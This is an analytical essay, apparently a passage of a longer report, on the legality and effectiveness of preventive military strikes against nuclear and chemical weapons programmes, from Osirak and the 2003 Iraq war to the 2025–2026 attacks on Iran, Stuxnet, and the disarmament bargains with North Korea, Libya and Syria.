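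By then China had carried out eight nuclear tests, including one of a hydrogen bomb. Soviet commanders could not be sure of destroying every weapon, and even a successful strike could have started a long war with the world's most populous country. On 11 September Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and the two governments opened border talks in October. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously intended to attack or used the threat to bring China to those talks.

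## What international law requires before force is used

Even if a government is certain that a hostile state is building nuclear weapons, it has no generally accepted legal right to attack for that reason alone. The threshold for a rational strike depended on the probability that a weapons programme exists, but the legality of a strike depends mainly on whether an armed attack has occurred or is about to, and on whether anything short of force could stop it.

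### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Owning a dangerous weapon does not by itself break this rule. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, declined to treat mere possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* points this out in its critique of the American case for the 2026 war.

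Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, states keep an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and they must immediately report their actions to the Security Council. They may also defend another state that has been attacked and asks for help. Customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty, adds two conditions. Force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful means have failed or would fail, and it must be proportionate to the aim of stopping the attack.

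The UN Security Council can authorise force without waiting for an armed attack. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 42 then allows military action if the Council considers sanctions inadequate. The Council could therefore lawfully approve a preventive strike if nine of its 15 members voted in favour and no permanent member vetoed it. But it has never expressly authorised an attack solely to stop a weapons programme.

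A government can also consent to foreign action on its territory. In 1994 Kazakhstan let the United States fly out about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium left over from Soviet times. Consent has to be genuine, and under the law of treaties an agreement is void if one state forced another into it by unlawfully using or threatening force. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to force years in advance, as some proposed AI agreements would require.

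### How close an attack must be

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". His words are still the starting point for arguments about striking first, including *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026).

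Governments disagree about even Webster's narrow exception. Some hold that a state may use force against an imminent attack, while others, especially in the Global South, insist that the attack must have begun, as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explained to Middle East Eye.

Supporters of a looser reading of imminence argue, as Bush's 2002 strategy did, that an enemy with hidden weapons could strike without warning. Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, argues in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack may come before the enemy has a weapon. Many lawyers now consider more than timing when they judge imminence, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*.

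In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a list of factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. They are how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it would continue a pattern of attacks, how much harm it would do, and whether there would be a later chance to stop it with less harm to others. In his view, an attack could count as imminent even if nobody knew where it would happen, provided there was a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it. He wrote these principles for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, but lawyers have since applied them to states.

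The legal scholar Michael Schmitt sets three conditions for striking first in self-defence in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The enemy must have irrevocably committed itself to attacking, it must have the means to attack, and the defender must be facing its last opportunity to protect itself effectively. If any condition is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive and, without Security Council approval, unlawful.

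Critics reply that such tests stop limiting force once governments apply them to future nuclear weapons. The possible harm is always enormous, so weighing it always favours the attacker and brings the legal test close to the one percent doctrine. The "last opportunity" also depends partly on the attacker's own weapons. A state whose bombs cannot reach a deeply buried plant runs out of time sooner than one with heavier bombs, so it could claim a right to strike earlier even though the target has done nothing different. The target could then cite the expected strike as its own reason to attack first.

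A panel that advised the UN secretary-general in 2004 rejected a right of unilateral preventive attack, warning that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It said states with good evidence should take it to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused to act, there would by definition be time to try something else. That argument holds when the Council refuses because the danger is distant, but a permanent member may also veto action to protect an ally.

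### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel justified its 1981 raid on Osirak as self-defence. All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The resolution also called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, because Iraq had accepted inspections and the IAEA had testified that they were working satisfactorily. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel has never opened its main nuclear facility, at Dimona, to IAEA inspectors.

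American officials gave different reasons for condemning Israel's raid. Just Security quotes a US statement that a state can't justify defensive force merely by showing that another state has the military capacity to destroy it. In the Security Council, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government based its judgement solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. Her reasoning left open whether a similar strike might be lawful after diplomacy had failed.

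The UN Security Council took no action after Israel bombed al-Kibar in 2007. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it did not admit that they had destroyed a reactor, and Israel did not admit the raid at the time. Other states' muted response is weak evidence that the law had changed, because Israel had offered no legal justification for them to accept or reject. Some commentators nevertheless read the response as tacit acceptance.

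### Whether the Council authorised war in 2003

The legal case for invading Iraq relied on three Security Council resolutions. Resolution 678 of November 1990 authorised states to use all necessary means to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to give up its banned weapons. Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously in November 2002, declared Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply.

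No Security Council resolution expressly authorised an invasion of Iraq in 2003. Britain and the United States argued that Resolution 687 had only suspended the authority to use force in Resolution 678, and that a serious breach of the ceasefire could revive it. They had relied on this argument when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. But Britain thought the Council had to decide whether such a breach had occurred, while the United States thought each state could judge for itself. Lord Goldsmith, the British government's chief legal adviser, described this disagreement in *The Attorney-General’s advice of 7 March* (2003) and wrote that he knew of no other country that shared the American view.

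Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and "consider" any further breach, without stating whether it had to decide anything. American officials told Goldsmith that France and Russia had tried and failed to insert a requirement for a second decision. Opponents of the war argued that a meeting without a decision would be a formality, since an invasion could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council's members opposed it. Goldsmith concluded that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without another resolution, but that a court might well disagree. His argument also required "hard evidence" that Iraq was not cooperating, and he thought the inspectors' views would be highly significant.

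On the same day, ElBaradei told the Council that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The head of the armed forces and the government's senior civil service lawyer asked Goldsmith for a clear answer, and on 13 March he decided that the "better view" was that war would be lawful. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* records that Goldsmith's office then asked Tony Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's private secretary replied the next day that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view", quoting Resolution 1441 in support.

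The inquiry concluded that senior ministers should have considered the question on the basis of formal advice. The Cabinet never received the 7 March advice, which set out opposing arguments. It received only a short statement that the three resolutions together authorised war. Foreign Office lawyers thought the invasion was unlawful without another resolution, and one of them, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. No international court has ruled on whether the invasion was lawful.

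### The strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018

The United States struck Syria in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. Syria had not carried out an armed attack on any of the three, and the Security Council had not authorised force. The Trump administration spoke of deterring chemical weapons but never published a full justification under the UN Charter. In 2018 Britain relied on humanitarian intervention, a claimed right to use force to relieve extreme suffering. The doctrine requires convincing evidence of the suffering, generally accepted by the international community, as well as no practicable alternative and force limited to what is necessary. Goldsmith called the doctrine controversial in 2003, and most states do not accept it.

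In both cases the missiles landed before international investigators had established what had happened.

| | Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Douma, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged chemical attack | 4 April | 7 April |
| Missile strike | 7 April | 14 April |
| State of the investigation at the strike | The OPCW had begun gathering information | An OPCW team was arriving in Damascus and had not reached Douma |
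| Finding on the chemical | Sarin or a similar substance, June 2017 | Reasonable grounds to conclude chlorine, March 2019 |
| Finding on responsibility | Syrian government, October 2017 | Reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force, January 2023 |

The later findings, which Russia and Syria rejected, supported the attackers' main accusation but did not show that all the targets were making chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the 2018 targets, the Barzah research centre, in November 2017 and reported no activity inconsistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

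The Council could not agree on either strike. On 12 April 2017 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the chemical attack and demanding that Syria cooperate with investigators. A year later Russia proposed condemning the missile strikes, but only China and Bolivia voted with it, while eight members voted against and four abstained. The defeat of that proposal did not make the strikes lawful, because states can oppose a condemnation for political reasons without accepting the attackers' legal argument.

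### How much proof a state needs

No treaty specifies how much evidence a government must have before using force in self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* describes broad agreement that a state may act on "clear evidence" of an attack in the reasonably near future, but lawyers have not agreed on what makes evidence clear.

The ICJ has required strong evidence but has not set a general standard of proof. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence when it destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible. Mines with Iranian serial numbers had been found near the warship, but the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It rejected the American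 claim, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised her colleagues for not naming the standard they had applied. In its 2007 judgement on genocide in Bosnia, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

The American legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell has argued for "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard comes from American law and lies between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers sometimes put it at a probability of about 75%, though courts give no figure. If each of Schmitt's three conditions had a 90% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 73%, just short of that figure.

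Schmitt also argues that when a state's leaders threaten to destroy another country and it is unclear whether they mean it, their state should bear some of the risk of error. The ICJ puts the burden of proof on the state that claims self-defence. Schmitt's approach discourages reckless threats, but the people who are bombed may have had no say in making them. The ICJ's approach is easier to apply after an attack, when investigators can examine fragments and serial numbers, than before one, when there is no such evidence.

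Article 51 requires states to report their actions but does not require them to publish the evidence. In 2004 Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a stricter system for preventive force. A government would present its case to the Security Council beforehand and accept an impartial investigation afterwards. If the investigators found that its claims were false, it would pay compensation and face other penalties. If the Council deadlocked, a coalition of democracies could decide. This would reduce the power of the veto, but states outside the coalition would have little reason to accept its authority.

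Governments object that disclosure exposes their sources. A photograph can reveal who was in the room, and once an intercepted call is published, the speakers know to change their equipment. The objection is stronger before a strike than after it, when some sources no longer need protection. The United States released photographs from inside al-Kibar in April 2008, seven months after the raid, but by then Syria had cleared the site, so inspectors could not compare the photographs with the building. After the al-Shifa strike, Sudan asked for a UN investigation and the United States opposed one, although investigators could have tested the soil without learning who had collected the first sample.

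Governments could also give evidence to inspectors confidentially, as they already do with the IAEA. This protects sources better than publishing it, but it helps only if the government considering an attack waits for the inspectors' answer and accepts it.

### Attacks on nuclear installations

A state with a right to use force is still limited in what it may attack. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations from attacks that could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

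Article 56 does not cover most of the sites in this history. It covers a working power station such as Iran's at Bushehr, but not enrichment plants such as Natanz and Fordow or a research reactor such as Osirak. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. Attackers must still follow the customary rules of war. These forbid them to target civilian objects or cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and require them to take precautions to limit civilian harm.

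The IAEA's General Conference, in which all its members vote, went further in resolutions of 1985 and 1990, declaring that any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the principles of the UN Charter. These resolutions are not binding, and an attacker will usually deny that the facility is peaceful. India and Pakistan avoided disputes over whether a facility is peaceful by agreeing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their agreement covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors, and the two governments exchange lists of sites every January.

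### The legal arguments over Iran

Israel told the Security Council in a letter that it attacked Iran in June 2025 to prevent imminent Iranian attacks, and that this was its "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. W. Casey Biggerstaff quotes the letter in the Lieber Institute's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (2025). He found that some legal scholars, including Milanovic, thought the attack manifestly unlawful, others were equally confident that it was lawful, and a third group was unsure.

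Supporters of the attack pointed to decades of Iranian threats to destroy Israel and to Iran's large stock of highly enriched uranium. Some, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argued that Israel could hardly protect itself once Iran had a working weapon. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* applied Bethlehem's factors and concluded that Israel was entitled to expect Iran to use a bomb as soon as it had one.

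Opponents answered that Iran had no bomb and, according to US intelligence testimony in March, was not building one. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack began, so it was hard to show that diplomatic options had run out. Schmitt concludes that the attack failed the traditional test of imminence, but that there were reasonable arguments on both sides under his own looser test.

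Biggerstaff offers a different argument for Israel, that it was responding to an attack that had already begun. Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and armed groups it supported had attacked Israel repeatedly. If these attacks formed one continuing campaign, Israel did not have to show that a nuclear attack was imminent. It would still have to show that bombing nuclear sites was a proportionate way to stop the campaign. The eight months that had passed since Iran's last missile attack weaken this case. The argument also depends on how closely Iran was involved in the groups' attacks, because the ICJ has held that arming and supplying a group does not amount to an armed attack.

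The American case for the war of February 2026 rests even more heavily on past attacks. In the State Department's memorandum of 21 April, Rubinstein argues that the United States and Israel had already been in a continuing armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. In his view, the United States was therefore defending itself and, at Israel's request, Israel. He expressly declines to rely on imminence, although Trump spoke of "imminent threats" when he announced the war. He also argues that a state in an ongoing conflict need not keep reassessing whether force is necessary and proportionate, though he thinks the American operations would pass both tests.

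Just Security's critique rejects this on the facts and the law. Trump had declared an official end to the June 2025 war, and Rubinstein identifies no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States after it. Omani mediators expected talks to continue the following week. In law, the existence of an armed conflict determines which rules protect soldiers and civilians, but it does not establish who had the right to fight. Russia, for example, could not have justified its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by pointing out that the two countries had been fighting since 2014. More than 100 international law experts likewise called the 2026 attack a clear violation of the Charter in a letter reprinted in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*.

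If Rubinstein's theory were correct, the United States would not need to prove anything about Iran's nuclear programme before bombing it again, because the right to use force would come from the earlier attacks. Iran could make the same claim against the United States and Israel during any pause in the fighting.

Even if Iran was attacked unlawfully, it did not have a right to strike anyone it chose. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) distinguishes Iran's missile attacks on American bases in Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates from its drone attacks on a gas complex in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi pipeline and a hotel in Dubai. The bases were military objectives, though Iran still had to take precautions to protect people living nearby. Self-defence could not justify the drone attacks, because those countries had not attacked Iran.

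## What strikes and threats have done to weapons programmes

A strike's value to the attacker depends on what happens to the weapons programme afterwards. A strike can destroy equipment, delay the programme, make the target more or less determined to continue, and change how much outsiders can see of its later work. Satellites can photograph the wreckage within hours, but the other effects take years to appear and may outweigh the destruction.

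Destroying equipment gains time only if the programme ends up waiting for it. Suppose a state will have enough plutonium for a bomb in three years but needs six years to design one that works. A raid on its reactor that delays the plutonium by two years does not delay the bomb, because the plutonium still arrives before the design is ready. If the raid delays the plutonium by four years, it delays the bomb by only one year.

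Leaders who survive a strike may decide that a bomb is not worth pursuing, or that they now need one badly. If they continue, they have good reason to hide the next plant from inspectors and bombers. If they do, the attacker cannot tell how much time the strike has gained.

### What Osirak could have produced

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb.

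In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water and was much less efficient at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

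Sabotage delayed the project before any air attack did. In April 1979 intruders blew up the reactor core at a French plant near Toulon, three days before it was due to leave for Iraq. Time's *Attack* reports that the damage delayed delivery by two years and that the French suspected Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made each year differed by a factor of eight. Reiter puts the minimum for a sophisticated bomb at 5 kg, but Iraq's engineers might have needed more. The times in the table are therefore the shortest possible, and they assume nobody noticed.

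| Who estimated | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The CIA thought that a uranium blanket around the core could raise plutonium output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would struggle to install one without the French or the IAEA detecting it. French technicians worked at the site continuously. IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the pool between visits. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have used more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

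Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that Iraq could have evaded these checks. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after Iranian aircraft bombed the site, and in January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout that would have made any cameras useless. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout the months when inspectors were kept out, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

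His answer is strongest for the early years. Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989, and in 1990, after invading Kuwait, it began a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, until war interrupted the work. Inspections would therefore have made diversion slow and easy to detect, but they would not have stopped a government willing to be caught.

### The raid and the secret programme

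On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Fuhrmann says the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, while Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) says it killed several Iraqi nuclear scientists.

That September Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. Jafar later recalled Saddam telling him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and must build it in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. The raid does not explain all of that growth, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran.

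Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha and could confirm that the reactor was in ruins. Meanwhile the KGB, the Soviet security service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise factories. They also learned to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair.

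The new programme relied mainly on enriching uranium, first with electromagnets and later also with centrifuges. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011) goes further than Reiter in *Revisiting Osirak*, arguing that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, although it also forced the country onto a harder and slower technical route. Until then, political support for a weapon had been "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of her research in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. She thinks Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience, which it could have used later in a reactor better suited to making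 plutonium. Reiter believes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. That claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and inspectors accused of exaggeration.

Those who credit the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it faced an American-led coalition in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed that the raid delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years, and the BESA Center says it set Iraq back by decades. Jeremy Tamsett argued more carefully in 2004 that losing the reactor forced Iraq into uranium enrichment, which posed problems its engineers could not solve in time. France also refused to rebuild Osirak. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts that refusal as an indirect benefit, because a strike can make foreign suppliers wary of the target.

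Reiter objects that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times Israel's estimate. He also notes that by 1991 Iraq had not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, or the device that starts the chain reaction. Iraq would have needed both, whatever material the bomb used, so plutonium from Osirak would probably not have given it a bomb by then. However, Iraq might have worked on the design sooner if it had expected plutonium sooner.

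We can't know how Iraq's programme would have developed without the raid, so any figure for the delay is partly a guess. The loss of visibility is easier to establish. Before the raid, Iraq's most worrying facility was a French-built reactor with foreigners inside it, but ten years later the most worrying facilities were buildings that foreign agencies did not know existed. That programme stopped because Saddam decided to invade Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

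### What the attack statistics can show

Fuhrmann and Kreps' 2010 study of attacks and considered attacks from 1941 to 2000 found that past violent conflict, a highly autocratic target and divergent foreign policies made an attack more likely. In 2020, Fox and colleagues re-ran the data and code behind the result on violent conflict and obtained the same figures. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps identified the right cases.

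Plans for strikes that were never carried out are hard to count because governments keep them secret. Fuhrmann's survey lists at least seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered striking the other before it had a bomb but did not. South Korea, for example, considered raiding North Korea's reactor site at Yongbyon as early as 1991.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran. They thought an Israeli or American attack was less likely than the press suggested, because neither country had fought an open war with Iran. Israel did not attack Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, after the two countries had exchanged direct fire in 2024. This fits their finding, although Iran's programme had also advanced a long way since 2012.

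In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes had delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. Even a direct hit might gain little. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the heavy-water plant in Norway and, by Fuhrmann's account, set back production by a few months.

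By one count, only two of the strikes since 1941 came in peacetime, those on Osirak and Syria's al-Kibar reactor. The finding that peacetime strikes cause delay therefore depends on two raids, and scholars still dispute the effect of one of them.

The cases are also far from a random sample, because states attack the programmes they can reach. The reactors in Iraq and Syria stood above ground, within range of a much stronger air force. Fuhrmann suggests that Zambia, by contrast, might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but had no means of destroying the plants. Programmes that states left alone because a strike looked too difficult or too risky do not appear in the record of attacks.

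An example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose four of ten weapons programmes each depend on a single known site, where a strike would cause a serious delay 75% of the time. The other six are dispersed, and a strike on them would do so only 20% of the time. If states attack only the first four, the recorded success rate will be 75%, but if they attacked all ten it would be 42%.

Selection can also make strikes look less effective than they are, because attackers choose their most hostile and determined rivals, who might have kept going after any setback. Nobody knows which bias is larger. In *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action*, Eisenstadt (2004) warned American planners against treating Osirak as a model for Iran, because the conditions that made the raid succeed were missing there.

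A programme's stage may matter as much as its layout. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a strike on a state with little nuclear infrastructure may persuade it that a bomb is not worth pursuing. A state that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster and has a greater stake in continuing, so a strike may speed up its programme. She expects mixed results for states in between. Her hypothesis is plausible, but she counts only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure before 2011, too few to test it.

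If she is right, strikes work best on programmes that are years from producing a weapon. *Attacking the Atom* likewise found that the successful attacks came well before any threat was imminent, when the legal case for them was weakest.

### Iraq from 1991 to 1998: bombs and inspectors

The 1991 Gulf War tested both bombing and inspection against Iraq's weapons programmes. The coalition bombed Iraq for six weeks, having largely destroyed its air defences. It badly damaged several nuclear sites, but Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed and that some facilities escaped because the United States did not know about them. Iraq's main biological weapons plant, al-Hakam, also survived untouched because nobody had identified it.

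The inspectors who followed destroyed much more. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots while an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away equipment for electromagnetic enrichment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within days. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all of Iraq's weapons-usable uranium. UNSCOM, the UN commission for Iraq's other banned weapons, supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq hid its biological weapons from the commission until 1995, and inspectors had the al-Hakam plant demolished the following year.

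Iraq accepted these inspections as a term of its ceasefire, under severe sanctions and the threat of more bombing, so they were not a peaceful alternative to force. The United States carried out that threat in January 1993, when it attacked the Zaafaraniyah plant with missiles. Fuhrmann says the attack significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment, but inspectors had already spent eighteen months dismantling that programme.

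Cooperation broke down in 1998, and the UN withdrew its inspectors on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes called Desert Fox. The two governments said they were weakening Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction, but according to Fuhrmann only one target, a plant with machine tools that could make centrifuge parts, seems to have had any connection with nuclear work. William Cohen, the American defence secretary, estimated that the bombing had delayed Iraq's missile programme by at least a year.

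Desert Fox may also have affected Iraqi morale. David Kay, who led the search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, told the journalist Thomas Ricks that Iraq's remaining weapons efforts had withered after the operation. Those efforts were already small, since Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks years earlier.

The strikes destroyed some buildings, but Iraq then did not let inspectors back for almost four years. Western agencies lost their best source on its weapons and filled the gap with assumptions and with informants such as Curveball. The loss of inspectors helped produce the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

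### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz without an air raid. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that a small change in speed can break it. According to the security company Symantec, Stuxnet took over the devices that set the speed. It raised their frequency from 1,064 hertz to 1,410, later dropped it to 2, and then restored it. Meanwhile it replayed normal readings to the operators, so they had no obvious reason to suspect sabotage.

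IAEA inspectors were still visiting Natanz, so outsiders could track how many centrifuges Iran was using. Iran was enriching uranium in 4,920 centrifuges in mid-2009 and in 3,772 by early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000. By November 2010 Iran was again using about 4,800, and by early 2012 about 8,800.

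American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), arguing from IAEA data that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the attacks. Both claims could be true if Iran would have expanded faster without the attacks, but no one can measure how much faster. Iran also had thousands of installed centrifuges not yet in use, which reduced the effect of the loss.

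Unlike Desert Fox, the worm left the inspectors in place. It also killed nobody and gave Iran no immediate reason to retaliate. But it could surprise Iran only once, because after security researchers identified it in 2010, Iran knew what to look for.

### Threats that ended in a bargain

In three cases a government under threat of attack gave up weapons or froze its work on them. Each time it received something in return, so it is hard to say what the threat alone achieved.

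North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after the IAEA found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon prepared plans to strike the site. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it", as Fuhrmann records. According to Reiter, General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that the North would invade the South if the United States struck the reactor.

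In June, while President Clinton's advisers were discussing reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework that October, North Korea stopped its reactor and halted work on two larger ones. The United States promised fuel oil and help getting two reactors less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

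The freeze lasted eight years. The two larger reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, were never finished. But the inspectors could watch only the frozen sites, and North Korea was meanwhile acquiring enrichment technology from Pakistan's A.Q. Khan. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, extracted plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a bomb in 2006. The agreement gained more time than most strikes have, but North Korea still wanted a weapon.

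Libya gave up more. In December 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to dismantle his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes under inspection. He had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network but had assembled very few working machines. In 2004 Libya also destroyed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs.

Supporters of the Iraq War said Libya gave up its weapons programmes out of fear. Libyan envoys approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion, and Gaddafi reportedly told Italy's prime minister that he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship stopped on its way to Libya with centrifuge parts, after which Gaddafi could no longer plausibly deny the nuclear programme. Yet Martin Indyk, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2004 that Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons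 in secret talks as early as 1999. By then it had spent years trying to escape the sanctions imposed after the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock weighed both explanations in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005). They gave much of the credit to diplomacy that combined pressure with a credible promise that Washington would stop seeking to overthrow Gaddafi if he changed his policies. The dates support a mixed explanation. Libya wanted a settlement before anyone invaded Iraq, but it was still buying nuclear equipment in 2003, so wanting a settlement had not been enough to make it stop. The threat and the intercepted ship probably explain why it gave up the nuclear programme that year.

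Gaddafi did not surrender everything. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new government declared mustard gas and several hundred filled shells that he had hidden from inspectors.

Syria's disarmament followed a more specific threat. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and President Obama prepared to bomb government forces. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Congress's approval was in doubt. On 9 September the American secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea the same day, and within a week the two countries had agreed a plan.

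Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of these left Syria in June 2014, during the civil war, and most were destroyed at sea or in foreign plants. Air strikes could hardly have achieved this, because bombing a chemical store may scatter its contents over people nearby. The American-led strikes of 2017 and 2018 are not known to have destroyed any chemical stocks.

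Syria kept some of its capability. Its government repeatedly amended the declaration as inspectors found traces of chemicals it had not reported, and OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for sarin attacks in 2017. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 further sites might have been linked to chemical weapons, compared with fewer than 30 his government had declared.

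The threat worked as far as it did partly because it was limited. Assad could keep power if he gave up his chemical weapons, and Russia, his main ally, wanted him to accept. A leader who expects an attack whatever he does has no reason to disarm. Gaddafi's fall made it harder for leaders to believe that disarming would keep them safe. NATO aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew him in 2011, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's earlier disarmament deal had been a way of preparing the country for invasion.

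### What other governments learn

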